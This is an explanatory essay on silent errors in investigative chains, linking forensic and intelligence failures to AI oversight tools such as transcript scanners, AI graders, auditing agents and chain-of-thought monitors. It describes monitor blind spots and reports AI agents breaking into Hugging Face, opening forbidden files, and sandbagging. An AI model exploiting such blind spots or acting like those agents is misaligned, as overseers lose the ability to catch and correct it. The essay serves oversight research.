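# Silent tool errors in investigations and in AI-assisted oversight

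## Investigative chains, silent errors and AI-assisted oversight

A silent tool error is a wrong result from ordinary software or an AI model that looks like any other result and comes with no warning. Investigations are especially exposed to these errors because investigators usually build on earlier results, so a mistake near the beginning can end up in a conclusion that seems well supported. Forensic laboratories and intelligence agencies have had this problem for decades. It now also affects the supervision of AI systems, because supervisors use other AI systems to search, grade and summarise far more material than they could read themselves.

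### A decision about 10,000 runs

Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through tasks on its own using programs such as a web browser, has made 10,000 recorded runs. Someone has to decide whether it misbehaved in any of them, for instance by cheating on a task or opening files it had no permission to open. Each run has left a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its commands and the replies. This is too much text for anyone to read in full. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, put some evaluation runs at 100 million to a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task.

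So tools carry out most of the investigation. A search tool retrieves the transcripts from an archive. A scanner, a program that looks for a pattern in them, flags the suspicious ones. A language model summarises the flagged transcripts, and a reviewer reads the summaries and writes a report.

This arrangement is an investigative chain, a series of steps that ends in a conclusion, with the result of each step used as an input to the next. An intermediate judgment is a result inside the chain that later steps rely on, such as "this transcript is harmless" or the unstated "these are all the runs". A tool here is any software or AI model that supplies an intermediate judgment. The agent is the overseen system, and the reviewer is the overseer, with or without help from AI assistants.

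If the archive is offline, the search tool returns an error message. This loud error causes little more than a delay. The error is silent if the search returns most of the transcripts with no sign that others are missing.

An ordinary line of code can cause a silent error. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which one line keeps only the runs marked complete. That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to check whether a hacking test had measured skill properly, and they point out that the right choice depends on the goal of the analysis. In the 10,000-run case, the same line could be a serious fault. A run that crashed while the agent was trying something forbidden counts as incomplete, so the line removes it before anyone has looked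 at it, and every later step works correctly on the wrong set of runs.

At the flagging step, Dubois and colleagues first used a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find cases where a model had refused its task. When they read transcripts by hand, they found that models word refusals in varied ways, sometimes using none of the obvious words. The scanner's output was the same whether it had missed a refusal or there was none. Scanners built on language models handle varied wording better, but they sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript. Such a false flag is usually less harmful than a missed case, because a person can check it against the transcript, while a missed case gives them nothing to check.

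The summary can mislead even when each of its sentences is accurate. A model might repeat an agent's own description of a forbidden act as "a workaround for a permissions problem", and the reviewer would have no reason to question the phrase. At the end of the investigation, the reviewer can truthfully write that the team searched the archive, scanned the transcripts and examined each flagged run, and that none showed serious misconduct. The report would look sound but could still be wrong because of a fault at any earlier step.

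### A real chain of the same shape

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case close to the invented example. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, selected by keyword search. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. An AI classifier searched them for particular kinds of behaviour, and AI analysts wrote up the findings. People read many of the agents' messages and some chunks of transcript, most of which the AI analysts had picked out.

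The first failure was in retrieving the transcripts. The investigators spent their first two visits working with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they took a random sample of messages that the agents had posted to one another and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. They could not find it for most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully would probably not have revealed this, because the missing activity was in other transcripts. A simpler and broader search later produced a nearly complete set.

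Later steps in the investigation had errors too. An AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR worries that some of the anecdotes in its account may be too charitable. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to spot-check. The investigators write that they had to defer to the analysts "to a substantial extent in practice".

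They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no group of people could have done the work in the days available. They therefore do not conclude that they should have worked without AI.

### Scalable oversight and the dependence on tools

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition emphasises a shortage of attention, and the second a shortage of competence. *Trustworthy Agentic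 AI* (2026) mentions both as reasons why human supervision does not scale, since an agent may act faster than a person can review its work or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. The 10,000 runs are mainly a problem of attention, since a patient expert could probably judge any one of them. A long argument in unfamiliar mathematics is a problem of competence, and extra time may not help.

The usual remedy for either shortage is to use AI to help. People want AI to extend their judgment in areas where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable in those areas. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a potential "dependency trap" in *Confirmation bias*.

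Researchers have proposed several solutions. In debate, two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, often a person, picks the winner. The judge only has to weigh the arguments, not solve the problem, which works if true arguments tend to be more persuasive. Process reward models score each step of reasoning, not just the answer. In recursive reward modelling, models trained to predict human preferences help to supervise other models, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgment. This hierarchy is itself a long chain of intermediate judgments, so it has the same problem it is supposed to solve unless something catches the errors along the way.

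*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical and the evidence for process reward models as coming mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have checkable answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies instead use AI tools to read and grade work, without the formal structure meant to encourage honest answers.

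*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI widens the gap by producing code, experiments and decisions faster than people can review them. It can also narrow the gap, because AI tools add to what the paper calls oversight capacity, meaning the understanding and resources available for checking. But a scanner with a silent fault appears to add capacity while adding very little to the oversight achieved. The paper also notes that little is known about how often errors introduced by AI get past human review.

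### The kinds of tool in use

The most common tool in 2025 and 2026 is the AI grader, a language model that reads an answer or a transcript and assigns a label or a score according to written instructions. Mohl and colleagues built graders to find four kinds of flaw in AI benchmarks, and the graders' quality varied considerably with the flaw and the underlying model. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, another 2026 project, uses a grader to check whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. *Transect* (2026), a system for analysing agents' transcripts, separates structural scanners, which extract information by fixed rules, from judged scanners, which ask a language model a question. An engineer can see what a structural scanner will miss by reading its rule, but usually finds a judged scanner's misses only by comparing its output with the transcripts.

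A critic is a model that points out flaws in a piece of work, its own or another model's, and leaves the verdict to the overseer. It can fail silently by finding nothing wrong with bad work, or by raising a plausible objection to good work.

Tools for searching and summarising transcripts help people find their way through a collection. Researchers use two of them, Docent and the open-source library Inspect Scout, widely enough that both appear across the literature on benchmark flaws. In one project described by Mohl and colleagues, researchers used Docent on 21,730 agent runs and found that one of the agents had been receiving leaked data. Someone reading runs at random would have been very unlikely to find this.

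Automated auditing agents go further and conduct much of the investigation themselves. They invent situations, converse with the system under test and report what they find. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a set of agents that helped the company examine its model Claude Opus 4. One found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic also maintains Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a 2026 study, Anthropic researchers used Petri to simulate deployments, then reviewed the transcripts by hand.

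Anthropic now routinely includes such audits in the system cards for its models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares that model with its predecessors on an automated behavioural audit, and also draws on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. An unofficial online rendering of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a page titled *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which reports 2,300 sessions for each model, with one AI probing the model and another scoring its behaviour. *Section 4b* of the same rendering describes a smaller version of the 10,000-run chain, a search for deliberate underperformance in which a model graded 1,000 transcripts and 20 went to manual review.

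Finally, some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. In tests across 24 environments, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors with access to this reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The company's researchers also worry that this advantage may be fragile, because changes in training could make a model's reasoning less informative. A monitor could then start missing things even though nobody had changed it.

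### Three separate questions

A clean report from a chain like this depends on whether the overseen system is trustworthy, whether the tools were accurate, and whether the overseer could have told if they were not. People tend to treat the report as an answer to only the first question, but one of these conditions can hold without the others more easily than one might expect.

If the agent in the 10,000 runs behaved perfectly, a scanner that never flags anything would have a perfect record and still be useless. A good record with well-behaved systems is therefore no evidence that a tool would catch a badly behaved one. In practice, a lack of flags does provide some evidence of good behavior. Mohl and colleagues found that where their scanners flagged little, human graders seldom found violations either. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the graders could see the scanners' output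 while they worked and, as Mohl and colleagues acknowledge, may have missed some violations themselves.

How accurate a tool can be also depends on the system it oversees. OpenAI says that monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can predict relevant facts about an agent's behaviour, depends on both the monitor and the agent. A poor result may mean that the monitor is weak or that the agent's reasoning is hard to read, and a better monitor would fix only the first problem.

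An accurate tool does not guarantee a better investigation either. *AuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents as auditors of models with hidden behaviours and found a "tool-to-agent gap". In two thirds of the runs that offered one useful tool, the auditors never called it. Auditors that received transcripts from Petri found some of the behaviours visible in them but missed others that they would normally have found by exploring. On one group of models, they did 5 percentage points worse than auditors without the transcripts. These figures may not carry over to people, but the mechanism, relying on a partial source because it is available, does not seem unique to AI.

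Whether an overseer can spot a tool's mistake depends partly on what the overseer knows. In Mohl and colleagues' study, scanners flagged missing software packages as a defect in a benchmark called CORE-Bench, although its designers had left them out on purpose. An overseer unfamiliar with the benchmark would probably believe this flag, which someone who knew the benchmark would dismiss at once. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Their framework separates an AI system's task from the layer of people and technology that oversees the system. Warning software belongs to the oversight layer and can fail like any other part of it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give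 too little weight to contrary information, adds to the difficulty.

### Forensic science and intelligence analysis as comparisons

Forensic science and intelligence analysis have many well-documented failures to learn from, while AI oversight has few. A fingerprint lifted from a surface goes through a database search and two examiners before it reaches a court. An informant's claim goes through an interviewer, a translator and an analyst before it reaches a national estimate. The people who use these chains are trained experts, so their errors are more instructive than those of careless amateurs. When a case went badly wrong, as with the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match after the 2004 Madrid train bombings or the American estimates of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, official inquiries obtained the files, interviewed the staff and traced where the error had entered.

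Inquiries of that kind are only beginning for AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks independent investigators would need: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour and search the training data.

The comparison has limits. A fingerprint examiner compares prints case by case, while a scanner can apply the same faulty instruction to thousands of transcripts before anyone looks at the first result. The tools also change much faster. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes. In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues published tests of scanners built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6; by August, METR's analysts were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an error rate measured in the spring may describe a tool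 that nobody uses by the autumn, the older fields are a better guide to how errors spread and how experts respond to them than to how often they occur. Overseers of AI do have the advantage that they can plant a known fault in a chain and run it again, which nobody can do with a national intelligence estimate.

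## How a tool gives a wrong answer without a warning

A tool can give a wrong answer without a warning when its input is wrong, when it lacks context that the question depends on, or when it has a fault. Suppose a scanner counts how often an AI agent opened forbidden files. If the archive supplied only half of the transcripts, the count will probably be too low even though the scanner worked correctly. If a user gave the agent permission in a message that the transcripts do not include, the count will be too high. If the scanner recognises file names only in lower case, it will miss some violations even with complete transcripts and all the context it needs.

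Most programs give an error message when they cannot carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that does not exist, or when the data fail a test that the programmer included, such as a check that every month is between 1 and 12. A wrong input causes a message only if the program can detect the error. The month check would catch a 13 but not March entered in place of May. Missing context rarely causes a message, because a program cannot take account of a fact that nobody gave it. A faulty tool may crash, but a program with a wrong formula runs to the end as usual. For example, researchers have tested AI agents by giving them calculators that multiply wrongly but still display a number.

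### The Danish telephone records

All of these problems occurred in a Danish case that became public in 2019. Mobile operators record the time of each call, text message and internet session, the numbers involved and the masts that carried it. Danish police can obtain these records, usually with a court order, and use them to find suspects. Prosecutors use them to argue that a defendant's phone was near the scene of a crime.

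The operators collect the records mainly to bill customers and run their networks, and each lays them out differently. Deloitte's *Undersøgelse af Rigspolitiets håndtering af historiske teledata* (2019), a review that the police commissioned, found 100 different layouts between 2011 and 2019, with 30 ways of writing the date in a single column. From November 2010, a unit of the National Police called the Telecentre converted the operators' files to a common layout and sent them to the police districts. The records then went from detectives to prosecutors to the courts.

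The Telecentre had added a timer to its software to limit how long detectives waited. If a conversion took more than 60 minutes, the timer sent the file anyway. The detective received a file that had the normal layout but was missing some rows, each of which recorded one call, message or session. Lentz and Sunde (2021), in *The use of historical call data records as evidence*, write that the system did not check whether processing was complete. Deloitte instead reports that the Telecentre had set up a check of the converted file against the original, but the timer overrode it. Two other faults removed rows. A software update made the program skip sections of some files, and between 2016 and 2018 the program did not account for a type of record, including forwarded calls, that one operator supplied.

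Deloitte compared the original and converted files for 19,386 requests. Rows were missing from 1,131 of them (5.8%), 4.5 million rows in total. Of these requests, 142 were missing only one row and 453 were missing more than 100. The number of detectives who worked from incomplete files may be higher than these figures suggest, because if the Telecentre later sent out a complete version, Deloitte compared that one, whether or not the detective had used it.

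A person reading such a file would have had little reason to suspect an error, because people do not make calls at regular intervals and a missing row looks like a time when nobody called. Lentz and Sunde write that if the missing row would have confirmed a defendant's alibi, the prosecution may treat the gap as a sign that the defendant is lying.

Another fault put some masts in the wrong place. The operators gave positions in two coordinate systems and the police used a third. For a short period in 2016, the software converted some positions twice, which shifted them about 82 metres west and 206 metres south, or roughly 222 metres in all. Deloitte thought this would seldom matter, since a mast's position shows only roughly where a phone was, but that it might in a dense city. Some other masts were more than 1,000 kilometres out of place, and Deloitte expected anyone using the data to notice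 this at once. Errors like the 222-metre shift are probably more dangerous, because they can change a conclusion and still look plausible.

Whether an error is noticeable can also depend on which field it is in. The software turned some empty fields into zeros. A telephone number of zero is plainly a mistake, but a zero in the field for an antenna's direction means north.

The original records also contained errors, which the Telecentre's software copied unchanged. Operators had moved some masts without updating the recorded positions, a problem that the Minister of Justice had acknowledged to parliament in 2015. Lentz and Sunde report that the newspaper *Politiken* compared the registered addresses of masts with their coordinates and found one mast whose address and coordinates were more than 100 kilometres apart. One operator also left out calls made with newer internet-based services from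 August 2018 to January 2019. Comparing the converted file with the original could not have exposed this, because the calls were missing from both. The police found out only because they had tapped a phone in one case and recorded a call that was missing from the operator's records.

Missing context can produce a wrong answer even when every record is correct. To list the phones near a crime scene, a network operator uses its coverage maps to select the masts that should serve the area. These maps typically assume that the phone is 1.5 metres above the ground. A phone high in a tower block may connect to a more distant mast outside the selection and so be missing from the list. A phone also does not always use the nearest mast, because a busy network, open water or leaves on trees can change the connection. A detective who does not know this may treat the mast's position as a good guide to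 the phone's.

### Why the errors lasted

The Telecentre relied almost entirely on loud errors. Its software accepted any file with the right name and file type. Deloitte found that staff looked further only if the conversion had failed to run or a police district complained. If an operator changed the layout of its files, staff would not find out unless the change stopped the program. The police had written the software themselves, and a single employee maintained it, according to EDRi's *Danish data retention* (2019), an account from a network of digital rights groups.

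Before December 2018 the districts generally assumed that the files they received were correct and complete. Comparing the number of rows in each file with the number in the original would have caught many of the faulty files, and the districts later adopted this check. The police switched off the timer on 8 March 2019, but two later files also lost rows, and the districts' own checks caught both.

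Prosecutors usually compared the telephone data quoted in the case report with the converted file attached to it. But the report's data came from that file, so the two would match however many rows the file had lost. Karoline Normann, who headed the Danish Bar and Law Society's criminal law committee, told the New York Times that defence lawyers had typically not questioned the data's accuracy. In *Flaws in Cellphone Evidence Prompt Review of 10,000 Verdicts in Denmark*, she says they must now learn that "evidence that may appear objective and technical doesn't necessarily equal high evidence value."

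Police districts and others had been reporting possible errors for a long time, according to *Afrapportering* (2021), the final report of Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, the independent group that supervised the later review of cases. The Telecentre mostly attributed the reports to temporary technical problems or user mistakes. Each explanation was probably reasonable on its own, but for much of the period nobody kept a structured record of reported faults, so there was little chance of seeing a pattern.

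After the software was corrected, the people who had already relied on it still had to be told about the error. The National Police concentrated on the technical problem and did not systematically involve the Director of Public Prosecutions until May 2019. The lawyers' organisations heard on 6 June, and the public on 17 June, more than three months after the timer was removed.

### What the Danish review found

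At the June meeting, the police said they needed to check 10,776 cases from 2012 to 2019. The first news reports, such as The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions*, raised the possibility that innocent people had gone to prison and that crimes had gone unsolved. On 18 August, as further errors came to light, the Director of Public Prosecutions suspended the use of telephone data in trials and custody hearings for two months. Detectives could still use it in investigations.

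Reports differ on who was released as a result. EDRi says about 30 people in pre-trial detention, while a Guardian headline referred to 32 "inmates", which some readers will have taken to mean convicted prisoners. EDRi's description fits better, because the suspension covered custody hearings and did not overturn any convictions.

The full review covered fewer than the 10,776 cases sometimes reported. A special task force had examined about 5,000 convictions by the end of 2020, giving priority to people sentenced to prison or deportation. Rigsadvokaten (2021), the Director of Public Prosecutions, describes these as cases in which the accused had denied guilt and received an immediate prison sentence. The task force found no grounds for reopening or appealing any of them. Police districts also rechecked 840 unsolved cases of serious crime against people, but the corrected data did not solve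 any of them or justify a charge. The Ministry of Justice then agreed to end the review without examining the lower-priority cases.

Thirteen convicted people asked the Special Court of Revision to reopen their cases. By April 2021, the court had refused 11 requests, one case had been shelved and one was pending. The supervisory group reports that in the shelved case, the task force found errors that could have affected the outcome but concluded that they did not meet the legal conditions for reopening.

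This is a surprisingly mild result for a fault that removed millions of rows. It is probably partly because an error could change a verdict only if the case depended on telephone data and the error affected a row that mattered to it. Lentz and Sunde report that the task force initially thought the data might have influenced the outcome in 38 of the first 213 convictions it reviewed, but it found no relevant errors in those 38. The result is good evidence that the faults did not cause many wrongful convictions for serious crimes. It is weaker evidence about minor cases, and about investigations that went wrong early without leaving any sign of it in the file.

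The review also had trouble getting complete data. In February 2020 the task force discovered that the Telecentre had mistakenly failed to give it the original records in every case. In June it learned that the Telecentre held another archive of telephone data in a format nobody had specifically mentioned. Both times it had to go back to cases it had already examined. In 24 cases neither the original nor the converted data survived, so the task force had to judge from the other papers in the file.

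The Minister of Justice announced 13 reforms in October 2019, including certified quality control at the Telecentre, better training, and a review of more than 400 IT systems used by police and prosecutors. Under new instructions, prosecutors must put the original records in the case file along with any converted version, a police report on the quality of the data, and a Deloitte note on its uncertainties.

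The minister also proposed an independent body to supervise technical evidence. Under the draft law, it would examine procedures but would not verify conclusions in particular cases. Lentz and Sunde think it should also take samples and perhaps check individual conclusions. The Danish experience supports them, because people established how much was missing by comparing actual files. In July 2021, the country's data protection agency criticised the police and ordered them to delete problematic data, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data*.

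### Eighty-four visits or one

The Danish police had only one program for converting their records. In the case of Casey Anthony, a Florida woman accused of murdering her two-year-old daughter, investigators used two programs on the same data and got two different answers.

The data were a Firefox browsing history that investigators had recovered from a part of the computer's disk that no longer belonged to any file. Prosecutors relied on it to argue that the killing was planned. One program, CacheBack, showed 84 visits to a page about chloroform, and the other, NetAnalysis, showed one. Eighty-four visits would suggest a determined interest in the subject, while one could be idle curiosity. Both are ordinary visit counts, and neither program gave any sign of a problem.

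The sheriff's office had produced the NetAnalysis report in August 2008 and the CacheBack report in December 2009, but the discrepancy came out only at the trial in 2011. John Bradley, who developed CacheBack, describes the sequence in an extract that Forensic Focus published as *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*. The prosecution introduced the CacheBack report through Bradley's testimony. About a week later, the defence introduced the NetAnalysis report while questioning the sheriff's lead forensic examiner. The CacheBack version was 2.8 RC2, and developers normally use the label "RC" for a test version shortly before release.

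Bradley learned of the other result while testifying, then reworked the program and concluded that there had been only one visit. ABA Journal's *Expert* reports that the jurors never heard about the correction, although Bradley claims to have told both a prosecutor and the sheriff's police. Cheney Mason, a defence lawyer, said the defence had not heard about it either.

ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues* summarises a press release in which the prosecutors gave a different account. They said that Bradley had contacted them on 23 June and recommended the program that found one visit. On 27 June the prosecutors discussed the discrepancy with another defence lawyer, Jose Baez, and both sides accepted the lower figure. Bradley sent further information to the wrong email address, so it did not reach the prosecutors until the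 evening of 4 July. They prepared a formal notice for the defence the next day, but the jury reached its verdict before they could deliver it. Bradley's lawyer later denied that Bradley had meant to accuse them of wrongdoing.

These accounts can be partly reconciled. The defence knew that the programs disagreed, since it had introduced the second report, but it may not have known that CacheBack's developer now thought the figure of 84 was wrong. Knowing that would have helped the defence much more than an unexplained disagreement.

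The jury acquitted Anthony of murder on 5 July 2011 and convicted her only of giving false information to the police. Nobody can say how much weight the jurors gave the wrong count. The account of the software fault comes from the faulty program's maker and the dates of disclosure come from the prosecutors, and both had reputations to protect. Bradley's admission that the rival product had the right number is easier to believe because it could hurt his own reputation.

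A second tool is a common safeguard, but here it helped little for about a year and a half. Someone also had to compare the two reports and ask why they differed.

### A fault in DNA software

For some tools, even a second result would not show whether the first was right. STRmix is a program that interprets DNA samples containing material from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the DNA findings are if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault had affected results in 60 criminal cases.

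A visit count has a right answer, which an examiner can in principle find by reading the browser's records. A likelihood ratio for a complicated DNA mixture is harder to check because it depends on a statistical model and on far more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand. An error is also hard to spot from the figure itself, since one million looks no more suspicious than ten million. Another program may give a different figure because it uses different assumptions, so a disagreement does not show that either program has a fault. Laboratories therefore need to validate such software on samples whose contributors they know.

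The people best able to find and explain a fault like this are often those who wrote the program. *The Dialogue Between Forensic Scientists, Statisticians and Lawyers* (edited by Pope and Biedermann, 2020) includes a commentary on computer code as a source of error by Duncan Taylor, Jo-Anne Bright and John Buckleton, who developed STRmix. Developers' knowledge is valuable, but a court with nobody else to ask depends on their willingness to look for and report faults.

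### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, did far more harm than any of these tools. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the person running the branch responsible. More than 900 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, most of them by the Post Office itself, and some went to prison.

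A shortfall on the screen looks the same whether someone has taken the money or the software has mishandled a transaction. The people running the branches often said that they could not explain the figures, but the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable. The Danish Telecentre had also discounted complaints but had little to gain by doing so, whereas the Post Office was recovering money based on Horizon's figures and had told courts that they were sound. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the system's internal records, which the accused could not easily examine.

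In December 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had created apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

A change in the law of evidence had made these convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended this. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. For most everyday evidence, such as till receipts, this saves time and does little harm.

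The Law Commission's presumption requires the defence to find a sign of malfunction, but a silent error may leave none in the output. The signs may exist only in fault logs, source code or other customers' complaints, which usually belong to the organisation whose evidence is in dispute. Lentz and Sunde write of a general "trust and naivety" about digital evidence and refer readers to a critique of the presumption by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues.

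In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It focused mainly on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and suggested that the change should not cover material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. The two kinds of evidence may be hard to separate. The Danish telephone records began as simple logs of calls, but most of the faults at the Telecentre arose when software rearranged them. Denmark's new instructions avoid part of this problem by requiring prosecutors to supply the original records and a quality report even when the defence has no evidence of a fault.

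## How doubt is lost when one judgment feeds the next

An investigation can have fairly reliable steps and still reach an unreliable conclusion. Suppose it has n steps, each with a probability p of giving a wrong result without warning, and someone checks every step and catches a share d of the errors. At any one step, the chance that an error occurs and gets past the check is p(1 − d), so the step ends up right with probability 1 − p(1 − d). Multiplying this figure by itself n times gives the chance that every step ends up right. The chance that at least one error survives is therefore:

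1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If an investigation has 20 steps, each wrong 2% of the time, and the check catches 60% of errors, the chance that at least one error survives is about 15%, compared with 33% without the check. The table shows how this risk changes with the number of steps and the quality of the check, at the same 2% error rate.

| Steps | No check | Check catches 60% | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
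| 5 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 55% | 18% |

When the risk is small, it is about n × p × (1 − d), so halving the number of steps helps about as much as halving the error rate of every tool. The check would have to catch about 97.5% of errors to bring the risk in the 20-step case below 1%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step does not make one at another more likely. Real errors often cluster. If one faulty software update affects all 20 steps, fewer investigations will contain an error, but those that do will contain many. The check may also tend to miss the same cases that the tool gets wrong, which would make d lower than it seems.

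The formula also assumes that the conclusion needs every step, which is often false. Most of the rows missing from the Danish telephone files, for example, probably had no bearing on a verdict. The 15% is the chance that an uncaught error remains somewhere in the chain, so the chance that the conclusion is wrong may be much lower.

Steps also differ in how often they go wrong. Suppose one of the 20 steps is wrong 20% of the time and the other 19 are each wrong 1% of the time. With no checks, the overall risk is 34%, about the same as before. A perfect check on the weak step would cut the risk to 17%, which is lower than the 20% that would remain after perfect checks on all the other steps. It therefore helps to find the weakest step before deciding what to check. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the weakest step was probably the retrieval of transcripts.

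### How tool error limits the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to measure how far a result that may be wrong should change someone's mind, which the survival formula does not show. This ratio, which STRmix calculates, is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *False positives in DNA identification 3*, a post on a statistics blog, works through a 2003 formula that includes laboratory error in the ratio.

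Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches one from a crime scene. If the suspect is the source of the sample, the profiles do match. The derivation assumes for simplicity that the laboratory always reports a real match, so the probability of the report is 1 in this case.

If the suspect is not the source, the laboratory could still report a match in two ways. The suspect may happen to have the same profile as the true source, which has a probability called the random-match probability, or RMP. Or the profiles may differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory may report a match by mistake, perhaps because someone switched two samples. The probability of such a mistake when the profiles differ is the false-positive probability, or FPP. Adding the two routes together gives RMP + FPP(1 − RMP), so:

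likelihood ratio = 1 / (RMP + FPP(1 − RMP))

The derivation also assumes that the laboratory's report depends only on whether the profiles match, and not on whether the suspect is the source.

If the random-match probability is one in a billion and the laboratory never makes a mistake, the likelihood ratio is a billion. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand comparisons of different profiles, the ratio falls to about 1,000. At that error rate, lowering the random-match probability from one in a million to one in a billion would raise the ratio only from about 999 to 1,000, because the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the false-positive probability.

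Whether a ratio of 1,000 is enough depends on the other evidence. The odds that the suspect is the source are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the odds at 2 to 1, the reported match raises them to about 2,000 to 1. But if the police have little reason to suspect this person, the odds before the test may be 1 to 1,000. The reported match then makes them even, although the jury may hear that only one person in a billion has the profile.

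A reported match can be as likely to be false as true, even when the laboratory reports only one false match in a thousand comparisons and so seems to be right 99.9% of the time. If it tests 1,001 suspects from separate cases, and only one is the source of the sample in their case, it will correctly report a match for that person and will also report about one false match among the other thousand.

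In the early 2000s, commentators generally put the rate of false positives in DNA tests between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. American courts often insisted on statistics about coincidental matches but rarely heard any about laboratory error. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, partly because of a DNA match, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the attacker's DNA from the victim's, and the mixture looked like Durham's type. Later DNA tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997. Repeating the first test might not have revealed the mistake, because the laboratory could have misread the mixture the same way again.

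The same reasoning applies to a scanner that searches transcripts for misconduct. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain misconduct, and the scanner flags all 10 along with 1% of the harmless runs. It will flag about 110 runs, of which only one in 11 involves misconduct.

A clean result has a similar limit, set by how often the tool misses something. If a scanner misses one bad run in five, an unflagged run is still evidence of good behaviour, but the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5. Incomplete retrieval can lower the limit much further. In a set like METR's first one, which held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, a single bad run would have about a 70% chance of being missing. Even a perfect reading of that set would be only about 1.4 times as likely to find nothing if there were no bad run as if there were one.

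### Treating a probable result as certain

In the early 1970s several psychologists tested whether people who know that an earlier result may be wrong allow for that in later judgments. They called the task multistage or cascaded inference, meaning reasoning in which one or more uncertain steps lie between the evidence and the conclusion. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) gives the example of a witness who reports seeing the defendant's car at the scene of a crime. A juror has to judge whether the car was there, whether that means the defendant was there, and whether the defendant's presence is a sign of guilt.

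One shortcut is to choose the most likely answer at each step and then treat it as certain. A juror who thinks there is an 80% chance that the car was there then assumes it was, and ignores the 20% chance that it wasn't. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) named the idea that people reason this way.

Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested 22 American soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. They had to imagine two urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. An experimenter chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew one or more balls from it. The soldiers did not see the balls but received a report of their colours from an agent who told the truth 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. Knowing the agent's rate, they chose the more likely urn and gave odds in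 its favour.

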